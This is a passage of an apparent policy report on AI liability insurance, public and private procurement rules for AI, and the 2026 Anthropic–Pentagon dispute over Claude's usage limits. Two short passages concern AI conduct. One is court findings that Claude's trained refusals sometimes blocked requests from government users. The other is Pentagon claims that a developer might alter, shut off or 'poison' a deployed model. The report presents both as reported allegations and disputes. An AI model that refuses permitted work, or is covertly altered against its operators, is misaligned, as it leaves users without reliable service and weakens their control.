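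AIUC-1 comes closer than the ISO exclusions to insurance that makes companies more careful, because a company must fix some faults before it can pass. One weakness, common among certificates, is that the company seeking the certificate pays for the audit, and AIUC gains more customers if more companies pass. Lax tests would lead to claims, which should correct this over time, but only if AIUC bears the losses. An underwriting agency that earns commission on policies backed by other insurers has less to lose from a bad certificate than they do. Published claims data would show whether certified agents cause less harm, but the market is too new to have much.

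Kenneally's research explains why insurers can't simply reuse their cyber insurance checklists for AI. She examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and judged that no standard cyber safeguard would have helped in 329 of them, or 92%. A password check, for example, can confirm who is using a system but not whether its advice is correct. The exact percentage deserves some caution because she made the judgments herself and her company sells an alternative. The basic finding is plausible, because many AI failures involve no intruder.

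### What OpenAI and Anthropic can insure

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, which the broker Aon helped arrange. Another person familiar with the policy told the newspaper that the amount was much lower. OpenAI had also discussed setting money aside to insure itself. Even the higher figure is much less than the billions of dollars sought in some lawsuits against the company.

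In October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. It warned that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. A single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

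Companies list almost every conceivable danger in such filings, partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding one. The warning alone is therefore weak evidence of a gap in Anthropic's cover. A smaller loss is better evidence. Insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had used in training, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that insuring its directors and officers was becoming more expensive.

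Sellers also mentions that some of Anthropic's indemnities, or promises of compensation, have no upper limit. This disclosure receives less attention than the catastrophe warning. A customer with such an indemnity can pass certain losses back to Anthropic, which then acts partly as an insurer. This protects the customer as long as Anthropic can pay. However, claims against many customers at once could all fall on Anthropic, and this kind of accumulation makes insurers nervous.

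Insurers have little influence over developers as rich as Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, and specialist policies don't give them much more over smaller ones. Testudo excluded developers from the start, and a policy worth tens of millions of dollars would barely matter to a company that has paid $1.5 billion to settle one case. Anthropic's filing gives a different reason why it may delay or restrict a model's release, which is that its own evaluations or monitoring show that the model needs more testing.

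### Coverage disputes in court

The most relevant ruling so far is about social media. A Delaware court ruled that Meta's insurers did not have to pay for its defence against thousands of claims by individuals, school districts and state attorneys general, according to Husch Blackwell's *Insurers Not Obligated to Defend Meta in Youth Social Media Lawsuits*. The claims allege that Meta designed its platforms to keep children using them in ways that harmed their mental health. General liability policies cover accidents, and the court reasoned that Meta had intended the design choices, so the harm was not an accident.

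The insurers won without an AI exclusion, and Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight* warns that they can use existing wording against AI claims too. The same question could arise if a developer tuned a chatbot to keep people talking and the chatbot allegedly encouraged a user to harm himself. Prompted by a lawsuit over Google's Gemini, SDV Law's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation* already asks whether such harm is an accident and whether suicide breaks the chain of causation.

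Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* objects that nobody has explained why intentional software design should be treated differently from the intentional design of any other product. Every manufacturer chooses its designs, so if a deliberate choice ruled out an accident, product liability insurance would pay for very little. The law firm also notes that the ruling concerned only the duty to defend Meta. A narrower version of the ruling's reasoning could still improve safety. If a developer knows that a feature harms some users and keeps it anyway, having to pay for that harm without insurance gives it a reason to remove the feature.

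In February 2026, U.S. Liability Insurance sued one of its customers, a South Dakota hotel, alleging that the owner had pressed the hotel's defence lawyers to file "meritless motions" that relied on AI. The insurer is demanding $1.5 million, according to Law360's *Insurer Demands $1.5M Over Hotel's AI-Based Legal Filings* (2026). The dispute does not involve an AI exclusion, but it shows that an insurer will try to stop a customer's use of AI that raises the insurer's costs.

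### Whether exclusions have changed the use of AI

There is very little public evidence that insurers have limited the use of AI. ElevenLabs had its agents tested to get insurance, but it also wanted to reassure customers and might have run similar tests anyway. No well-documented case shows a company withdrawing an AI system because an insurer refused to cover it.

Contractors have increased their use of AI while insurers have been filing exclusions. In a 2026 survey by the software company ServiceTitan, 38% of contractors said AI had measurably affected their business, up from 17% a year earlier. The most common use was cost estimating, the task Levin warned about. This suggests that any deterrent effect of the exclusions is small so far, though AI use might have grown faster without them, and many policies had probably not yet come up for renewal.

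One reason may be that customers don't know about the exclusions. Kenneally says many companies have lost cover they thought they had, often without notice. A hidden exclusion determines who pays after an accident, but it can't make anyone more careful.

If customers know about an exclusion, those who can pay for their own AI accidents have a reason to check AI output or stop using AI for dangerous tasks. The exclusion has much less effect on a business with too few assets to pay. Suppose a small contractor with $100,000 in assets causes an $800,000 injury through an AI-assisted drawing. A typical $1 million policy would have paid the victim in full. With the exclusion, the contractor has somewhat more reason to be careful, but the injury bankrupts it and the victim can collect at most $100,000, losing at least $700,000 of compensation.

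For now, exclusions seem mainly to leave small businesses and the people they harm uninsured. Large businesses may respond better, but they are also more likely to have brokers who can negotiate the exclusion away.

Construction contracts often require proof of liability insurance, and Gallagher warns that many public agencies still assume a standard policy gives broad protection against injury claims. An agency that reads the policy's endorsements before hiring a contractor can ask the contractor to have any AI exclusion removed, and can restrict the use of AI on the project if the insurer refuses.

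## Purchasing rules of governments and large organisations

A public agency can ask suppliers about much more than insurance. Most organisations buy AI instead of building it, according to *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026), a report from techUK, Britain's technology trade association. The best time for them to reject a system or insist on changes is before they sign the contract.

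### How a purchase becomes a constraint

A hospital that wants to buy a triage tool can start with an eligibility rule, such as accepting bids only from vendors that hold a security certificate. It can ask bidders for documents on the tool's training data and known faults, and then run the tool on past patients' records to see how many urgent cases it misses. In the contract, it can forbid the vendor from training on patients' data. Once staff are using the tool, the hospital can monitor its errors and cancel the contract if the vendor doesn't fix them.

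A vendor will normally choose the cheapest response to a hospital's request. If the hospital only wants information, the vendor writes a document. If it objects to a setting or filter, the vendor can make a special version for that customer, as several AI developers have done for the US government. The vendor changes the product for everyone when a second version would cost too much to maintain, or when other customers would complain about the same fault.

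| Step | Example | What the vendor will probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rule | Only vendors with a security certificate may bid | Get the certificate, often for a separate version |
| Documents | Bidders must describe the tool's known faults | Write a document or reuse an old one |
| Acceptance test | The tool must catch 90% of urgent cases in past records | Improve the product or withdraw the bid |
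| Contract clause | The vendor must not train on patients' data | Change the settings for this customer |
| Monitoring | The vendor must report error rates every quarter | Fix faults that other customers share |
| Termination | The hospital may cancel if a fault persists | Fix the fault if the contract is worth keeping |

The acceptance test is the most likely of these steps to improve a product for everyone, because a vendor can't pass it with paperwork alone. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records software, had already sold a sepsis warning model to hundreds of hospitals when University of Michigan researchers tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays. They reported in 2021 that it had missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Epic disputed the findings, but in 2022 it overhauled the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before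 using it. Any hospital with good records could have run a similar test before relying on the model.

### The White House budget office's memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued two memoranda on 3 April 2025, one on using AI and one on buying it. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article, calls such documents "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into procedures. The memoranda replaced President Biden's but kept much of their structure, including a chief AI officer in each agency, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

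The main safety rules are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A triage tool in a federal veterans' hospital would almost certainly count. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and give people a way to appeal against its decisions. They had a year to document these practices and must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply.

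An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but the agency must publish a summary of each waiver. Small pilot projects are exempt. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a patient harmed by an untested tool could not rely on it in court.

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) makes these duties purchasing requirements. Agencies must test products as far as they can before choosing one. The contract must let them keep testing afterwards with their own data, which the vendor should not be able to see. A vendor that saw the data could tune its product to pass the tests. The contract must also permanently bar the vendor from training its commercial models on non-public government data unless the agency consents.

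OMB is less firm about updates. It only encourages agencies to make vendors show that a new version meets the agreed standard before releasing it, and agencies only have to consider asking for notice of new features. This is a serious weakness because a vendor can replace the model that the agency tested. The purchasing rules also exempt national security systems, intelligence agencies and common commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

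On 11 December 2025, the day President Trump signed his order against state AI laws, the Office of Management and Budget issued the memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It carries out Trump's earlier order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" and sets two principles for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A model must be "truth-seeking", which includes admitting uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete. It must also be ideologically neutral, and its developer may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

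The truth-seeking principle has some value for safety, because a benefits officer who trusts a confident but false answer could deprive someone of money. The neutrality principle concerns political content. Agencies must ask every vendor for its usage policy, a description of the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. They can also ask for the results of bias tests and for any changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules, which could reveal which products a developer had altered to satisfy California or the EU.

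Vendors can meet most of these demands with documents they already have. But OMB tells agencies to make the requirements "material" to payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a problem. Under the False Claims Act, an anti-fraud law, a company that knowingly lies about a material requirement can also owe three times what the government lost.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, doubts that agencies will use these powers. Her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, joined others in warning OMB that xAI's chatbot Grok had repeated Holocaust denial talking points and claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, but the administration kept expanding its use of Grok. Most leading developers already had contracts, and agencies have to add the new terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable"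 or before extending them. xAI's 18-month contract began in September 2025.

Hickok also objects that vendors test themselves, since the December memorandum doesn't require independent evaluation. This is only partly right, because the April memorandum on buying still applies and requires agencies to test products "to the greatest extent practicable". But an agency short of engineers can use that phrase to justify doing less testing.

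### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, so one GSA clause can apply to many sellers. Its first draft on AI, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out on 6 March. It would have let the government use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", the kind of licence that Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon. It would also have barred the AI from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

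Both terms protected the government's freedom of use but reduced safety to some extent. A supplier could not have enforced a ban on using its model for mass surveillance where that surveillance was lawful. Filters that block dangerous requests are often discretionary too, meaning no law requires them. The draft did not require developers to retrain a model, so it mainly threatened the rules and filters they add around it.

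After suppliers objected, GSA removed both terms in June and limited the government to the uses set out in each contract, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The June draft was stricter on neutrality. It required suppliers to "ensure" compliance with the principles, while the March draft had asked for "commercial efforts" to follow them. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence but still asked for a phased timetable.

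GSA issued the final clause at the end of September, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. It is a "class deviation", a change to the agency's purchasing regulations that lasts until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large set of standing contracts, on 6 November, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause overrides a supplier's own terms of service where they conflict.

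*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the terms most relevant to safety. A supplier must tell the government within seven days about a change that materially weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes answers less truthful. The government may run its own automated tests for safety, bias and truthfulness, and may suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft would have allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem.

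The seven-day rule gives the agency a chance to react when a developer weakens its guardrails, but doesn't prevent the change. The notice is useful only if someone at the agency reads it and can judge it. The developer has to tell only the government, so a hospital using the same model might never hear of the change. The financial penalty is also limited, because if the government ends an order over a breach of the terms, the supplier pays at most 25% of the order's value towards removing the system.

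GSA also softened the political terms. It removed the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments", and suppliers need only make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government's tests may still look for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the digital rights group EFF objects that people could interpret this phrase very differently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, thinks the final text leaves less room for political abuse (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Both seem right, since officials can still penalise a model for political content but have fewer grounds to do so.

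### California, the EU and Britain

California's purchasing guidelines of March 2024, which followed an executive order that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2023, first required bidders to disclose any generative AI in what they offer and agencies to assess the risk before buying. In March 2026 Newsom ordered officials to recommend certifications in which AI companies would also explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. A vendor could meet such a requirement by describing its existing policies, unless the state also checks them. Congress seems unlikely to stop such rules, since even the July version of the FRONTIER Act leaves states free to set conditions for their own purchases.

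Cities have less money to spend, so some of them share the work of setting purchasing rules. The GovAI Coalition, which San José founded in 2023 with other local governments, publishes model contract terms that any town can copy and a standard fact sheet for vendors to fill in. A vendor selling to hundreds of towns can answer one set of questions, and a town without an AI specialist at least knows what to ask.

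In the EU, most duties for high-risk AI don't start until December 2027, but public buyers can already impose similar ones by contract. The European Commission's network for public buyers offers model clauses, which build on terms that Amsterdam wrote in 2018. The latest edition, from March 2025, has a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other AI. The full version follows the AI Act closely, with duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, and gives the buyer a right to audit.

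These clauses are voluntary. They leave out payment, liability and intellectual property, so the buyer has to attach them to a complete contract. They could still matter beyond the contracts that contain them, because a supplier that meets them in 2026 has already done much of the work that the law will later require. If the EU postpones its rules again, suppliers will have less reason to accept the clauses.

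British government guidance suggests that departments ask bidders how they will use AI to deliver a service, but the questions are optional. In late 2024 the government also introduced a self-assessment tool called AI Management Essentials, which it hoped to build into its purchasing policy, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace*. Companies that assess themselves have an incentive to rate themselves favourably.

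Britain's Procurement Act 2023 may be more useful, although it is not about AI. A public body signing a contract worth more than £5 million normally has to set at least three performance indicators and publish how well the supplier does on them. If a department chose an AI system's error rate as one of them, competitors and journalists could see the result.

### Banks, hospitals and large companies

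Private buyers usually start with a questionnaire. A large company may send a supplier hundreds of questions about security, data and, increasingly, AI. Suppliers get so many questionnaires that they keep standard answers ready, and the buyer's staff may not read the answers closely if they already want the software. A questionnaire is still useful to the buyer after an accident, because a false answer can support a claim for breach of contract.

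A certificate spares buyers and suppliers some of this work. The best-known one for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it deals with suppliers and complaints. An outside auditor examines the organisation, returns for a check each year and repeats the full audit after three years. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, and the organisation can leave out any that it justifies as irrelevant.

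An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a system for managing risk, not that its product is safe. A company could record that its triage tool misses some sepsis cases, decide that the risk is acceptable and still pass. AIUC-1, the insurance-linked standard, comes closer to certifying a product because it requires tests of the AI agent itself. Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Anthropic all have the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for at least some of their services, so it does little to help a buyer choose between them.

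Audit rights let a buyer check a supplier for itself. In guidance issued in 2023, American bank regulators told banks to investigate suppliers and consider negotiating a right to audit them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, makes such rights compulsory in contracts for technology that supports critical functions. These contracts must also let the firm's regulator inspect the supplier. Few other private customers can get audit rights from a large cloud company, which will usually offer a report by its own auditor instead.

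Many hospitals don't test the AI they buy, despite strong safety reasons to do so. In *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals. About 65% used AI or other predictive models, mostly from the company that supplied their records software. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked one for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to run these checks, so patients at poorer hospitals may face more risk from the same product.

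### Do buyers and suppliers comply?

The best evidence on compliance concerns the inventories in which US federal agencies list their uses of AI. An agency that can't list its AI systems can hardly monitor them. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that only 5 of the 20 agencies with inventories had given complete information about every use, while the other 15 had gaps or errors. A year earlier, Stanford researchers looked for public evidence that agencies were meeting their duties under two executive orders and a law on AI, and found it for fewer than 40% of the requirements.

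Later inventories were larger. At the beginning of 2025, agencies reported 2,133 uses of AI outside the military and intelligence services, according to Hickok. The new administration took that information off its AI website. OMB kept the yearly inventory, but none had appeared by the November 2025 deadline, and the combined list was still incomplete in March 2026.

A California law required the state's technology department to list the high-risk automated systems that state agencies used. After surveying nearly 200 agencies, the department reported in 2025 that there were none. Yet the prison system uses software that scores how likely inmates are to reoffend. The agencies had assessed their own systems, and each had a reason to read "high-risk" narrowly. Britain has had similar trouble. Central government departments have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools since 2024, but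 by January 2025 the public register held only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

Much less is public about suppliers, because most contracts are private. Figures from the contract-analysis company TermScout, which Stanford Law School researchers discussed in 2025, suggest that roughly nine in ten AI suppliers capped their own liability and a similar share claimed broad rights to use customers' data. These figures come mostly from standard terms, which small businesses usually accept unchanged but large customers can negotiate.

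### Can buyers set a standard for the whole market?

The best argument that purchasing rules can affect the wider market comes from older products. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy only computers that met the government's Energy Star standard for saving power. Manufacturers had little reason to make a wasteful version for everyone else, and within a few years most new computers complied. A 2014 study of Californian cities by Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel found that when a city required green certification for its own buildings, private developers there also sought it more often, partly because local architects and suppliers had learned how to meet the standard.

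The same could happen with some requirements for AI. Other buyers could easily copy a safety test that a government develops for its own purchases. Developers also prefer to train one large model for all customers, so a buyer's demand that affects training would affect every customer. Companies may adopt outside checks to reassure customers and investors, according to research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies AI and society. The institute cites Volvo, which designed the modern seat belt in 1959 and let rivals use the patent, years before governments required drivers to wear one.

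The Institute's own interviewees were less hopeful, and told it that companies would not have enough reason to pay for audits without regulation and liability, Computer Weekly reports. Energy Star also had the advantage that anyone can measure how much power a computer uses, while buyers have no agreed measure of whether a chatbot is safe. Developers can also satisfy many demands with a separate version for government.

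Many buyers also lack the skill to check what sellers tell them. According to techUK, procurement staff rarely ask for a model card, the developer's summary of a model's training, limits and test results, largely because they don't know how to interpret one. The verdict from its March 2026 workshop that sellers' disclosures are "largely inadequate" is more convincing because sellers took part as well as buyers. techUK also found that suppliers regularly switch on AI features in products that customers have already bought, sometimes without telling them. The buyer then cannot set an eligibility rule or run an acceptance test before the features are in use.

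Even the US government has limited bargaining power, and it has often used that power to get lower prices. xAI charged each agency 42 cents for its 18-month contract, and OpenAI charged $1. Neither company would worry about losing such sums, but they might worry about losing access to government staff. In October 2026 GSA announced a 40% discount on the use of Anthropic's models, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). A low price can make safety terms harder to get, since the supplier has less revenue to pay for special tests.

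Smaller buyers can still copy the parts of a government contract they can use. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends borrowing the structure of GSA's clause, which combines notice of a model change, access to the new model and testing by the buyer. GSA's March draft set a 30-day overlap between the old and new models for a major version. A hospital with a few hundred well-chosen patient records could run its test in that time and learn whether the new model was worse before the old one was withdrawn.

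## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use

Suppliers also set conditions on a sale through their usage policies. In early 2026 the Pentagon refused to accept two of the limits in Anthropic's policy. When Anthropic would not remove them, the Pentagon tried to exclude the company from all military work.

### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in 2024. Their terms were looser than ordinary customers'. By January 2026 they could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but their terms still barred "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had not treated these limits as a danger. It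 gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the weapons limit because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control lethal weapons without a person, given the harm a mistake could do. He defended the surveillance limit by arguing that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible. For example, officials can lawfully buy commercial records of people's movements, and AI could combine such records into profiles of millions of people. Better models might one day remove his reason for the weapons limit, but they would make the surveillance concern more serious.

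Anthropic could not enforce either limit by technical means. Once it hands the model over to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see what users ask, change the model or shut it down. It does train Claude to refuse some requests, and that training stays in the model wherever it runs. The difference between a contract term and a trained refusal became important in court.

### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of what the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

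Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If he refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the government needed it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

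On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon and Google, which provide cloud computing to both the military and Anthropic, to choose between them.

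Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and within days the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, had written the memo that justified the designation. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

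### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the Pentagon exclude a risky technology supplier. Anthropic had to sue in two courts because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the newer law.

| | Law of 2010 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
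| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage government information technology, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Latest result | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

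Both laws require the secretary to find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

### The California rulings

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction that blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under the 2010 law, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary means. The General Services Administration restored access to Claude on 3 April, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026).

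In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims and found it entitled to a permanent injunction. She read the 2010 law as aimed at covert sabotage, not open arguments about contract terms. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model and that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with the company.

The Pentagon had also changed its account of the danger. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during a military operation. A week later, after Anthropic had submitted evidence that it could not access a deployed model, he wrote only about the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to use it.

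She also found serious faults in the procedure. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating the contract. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered less intrusive measures, and Anthropic had no chance to respond before the ban.

Lin's broadest finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had quietly refused the contract term. Lin rejected this partly because the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years. The Pentagon's lawyers had also said they feared hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed, which suggested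 to her that accepting the term would not have protected Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit

On 8 April a panel of the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They agreed to hear the case quickly. The two spring rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies, MeriTalk reported.

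The same three judges decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, No. 26-1049) on 25 September 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for excluding Claude. Anthropic admitted that it trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed.

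The majority's reading of the statute decided the case. Anthropic argued that the law was about hostile states and other bad actors. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account by a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant it. On that reading, neither word requires a bad motive, and what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

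Katsas and Rao also rejected the constitutional claims. In their view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. They considered prompt notice and a later chance to contest the decision enough for due process.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as directed at "nefarious actors" who use deception, and thought the majority's definition would make a contractor a risk as soon as it was willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon found unreasonable. This is a serious objection, because almost every software licence restricts what the buyer can do, for example by capping the number of users. The secretary would still have to find a threat to national security, but the majority gave him considerable deference on that question.

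The courts split partly because of this difference in wording, since an openly uncooperative American company fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary". The judges also drew different conclusions from what appear to be the same incidents. Lin found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model when Claude refused its requests, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. In the case of the overseas operation, an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's role, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that he had no objection.

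These facts are poor evidence of sabotage, as Lin found, but better evidence that a model might not do what a commander needs, which worried Katsas and Rao. In oral argument in May, Katsas said AI would be "totally different" in three months, so the current model's behavior did not much matter (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). But the same worry applies to every supplier's next model, so it cannot by itself justify excluding one company unless that company's limits make a refusal more likely.

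On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Clearinghouse's November summary lists the case as ongoing and mentions no settlement. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was also expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

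### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said its models would not direct autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. The contract tied these limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. After criticism, OpenAI added a term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

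In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was criticising a direct competitor, but he had a point about the wording, because a limit that only repeats current policy adds little when the Pentagon can change that policy. OpenAI's arrangement may still have been easier to enforce than Anthropic's. OpenAI said it would run the models in its own cloud with its own safety filters and keep its security-cleared staff involved. Anthropic's wording was stricter, but the company could not see what the military did with Claude.

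Google and the other suppliers that accepted such broad terms only had to let the government decide on the uses that Anthropic refused. They did not have to agree to those uses.

### Contractors and the cost to Anthropic

Before the March injunction, defence contractors were reviewing their use of Claude, and many were looking to stop. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told Lin's court that members faced "a compliance crisis" because some had already built Claude's output into what they sold the government.

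In court, government lawyers described a much narrower ban than Hegseth had announced. Wiley reports that they conceded contractors could still use Claude for commercial customers and other agencies. Under the 2010 law, contractors could even use it as a general tool to write software for a military system. Few companies will rely on this fine distinction if a mistake could lose them their Pentagon work. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

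Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It gave this forecast to win an injunction, and the worst measures never stayed in force for long. The government pointed out that the company's valuation had risen and that agencies had not ended its federal contracts. Lin thought this showed that her injunction was working.

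The government also kept seeking Anthropic's help. In April Amodei held what the company called productive talks at the White House about Mythos, its new model with advanced hacking skills. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it. Civilian agencies could still buy Claude, and by October they could get it at a discount. Anthropic had lost a large customer, but only one part of its business. A consumer boycott of OpenAI over its Pentagon deal also brought Claude new users.

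### Who should decide

The government's best argument is about democracy, since voters can remove a president and Congress can outlaw a weapon, but neither can remove Amodei. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief for the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a vendor which keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether its product will work. As an example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If several suppliers had such rules, officers would have to remember whose permission they needed for each model.

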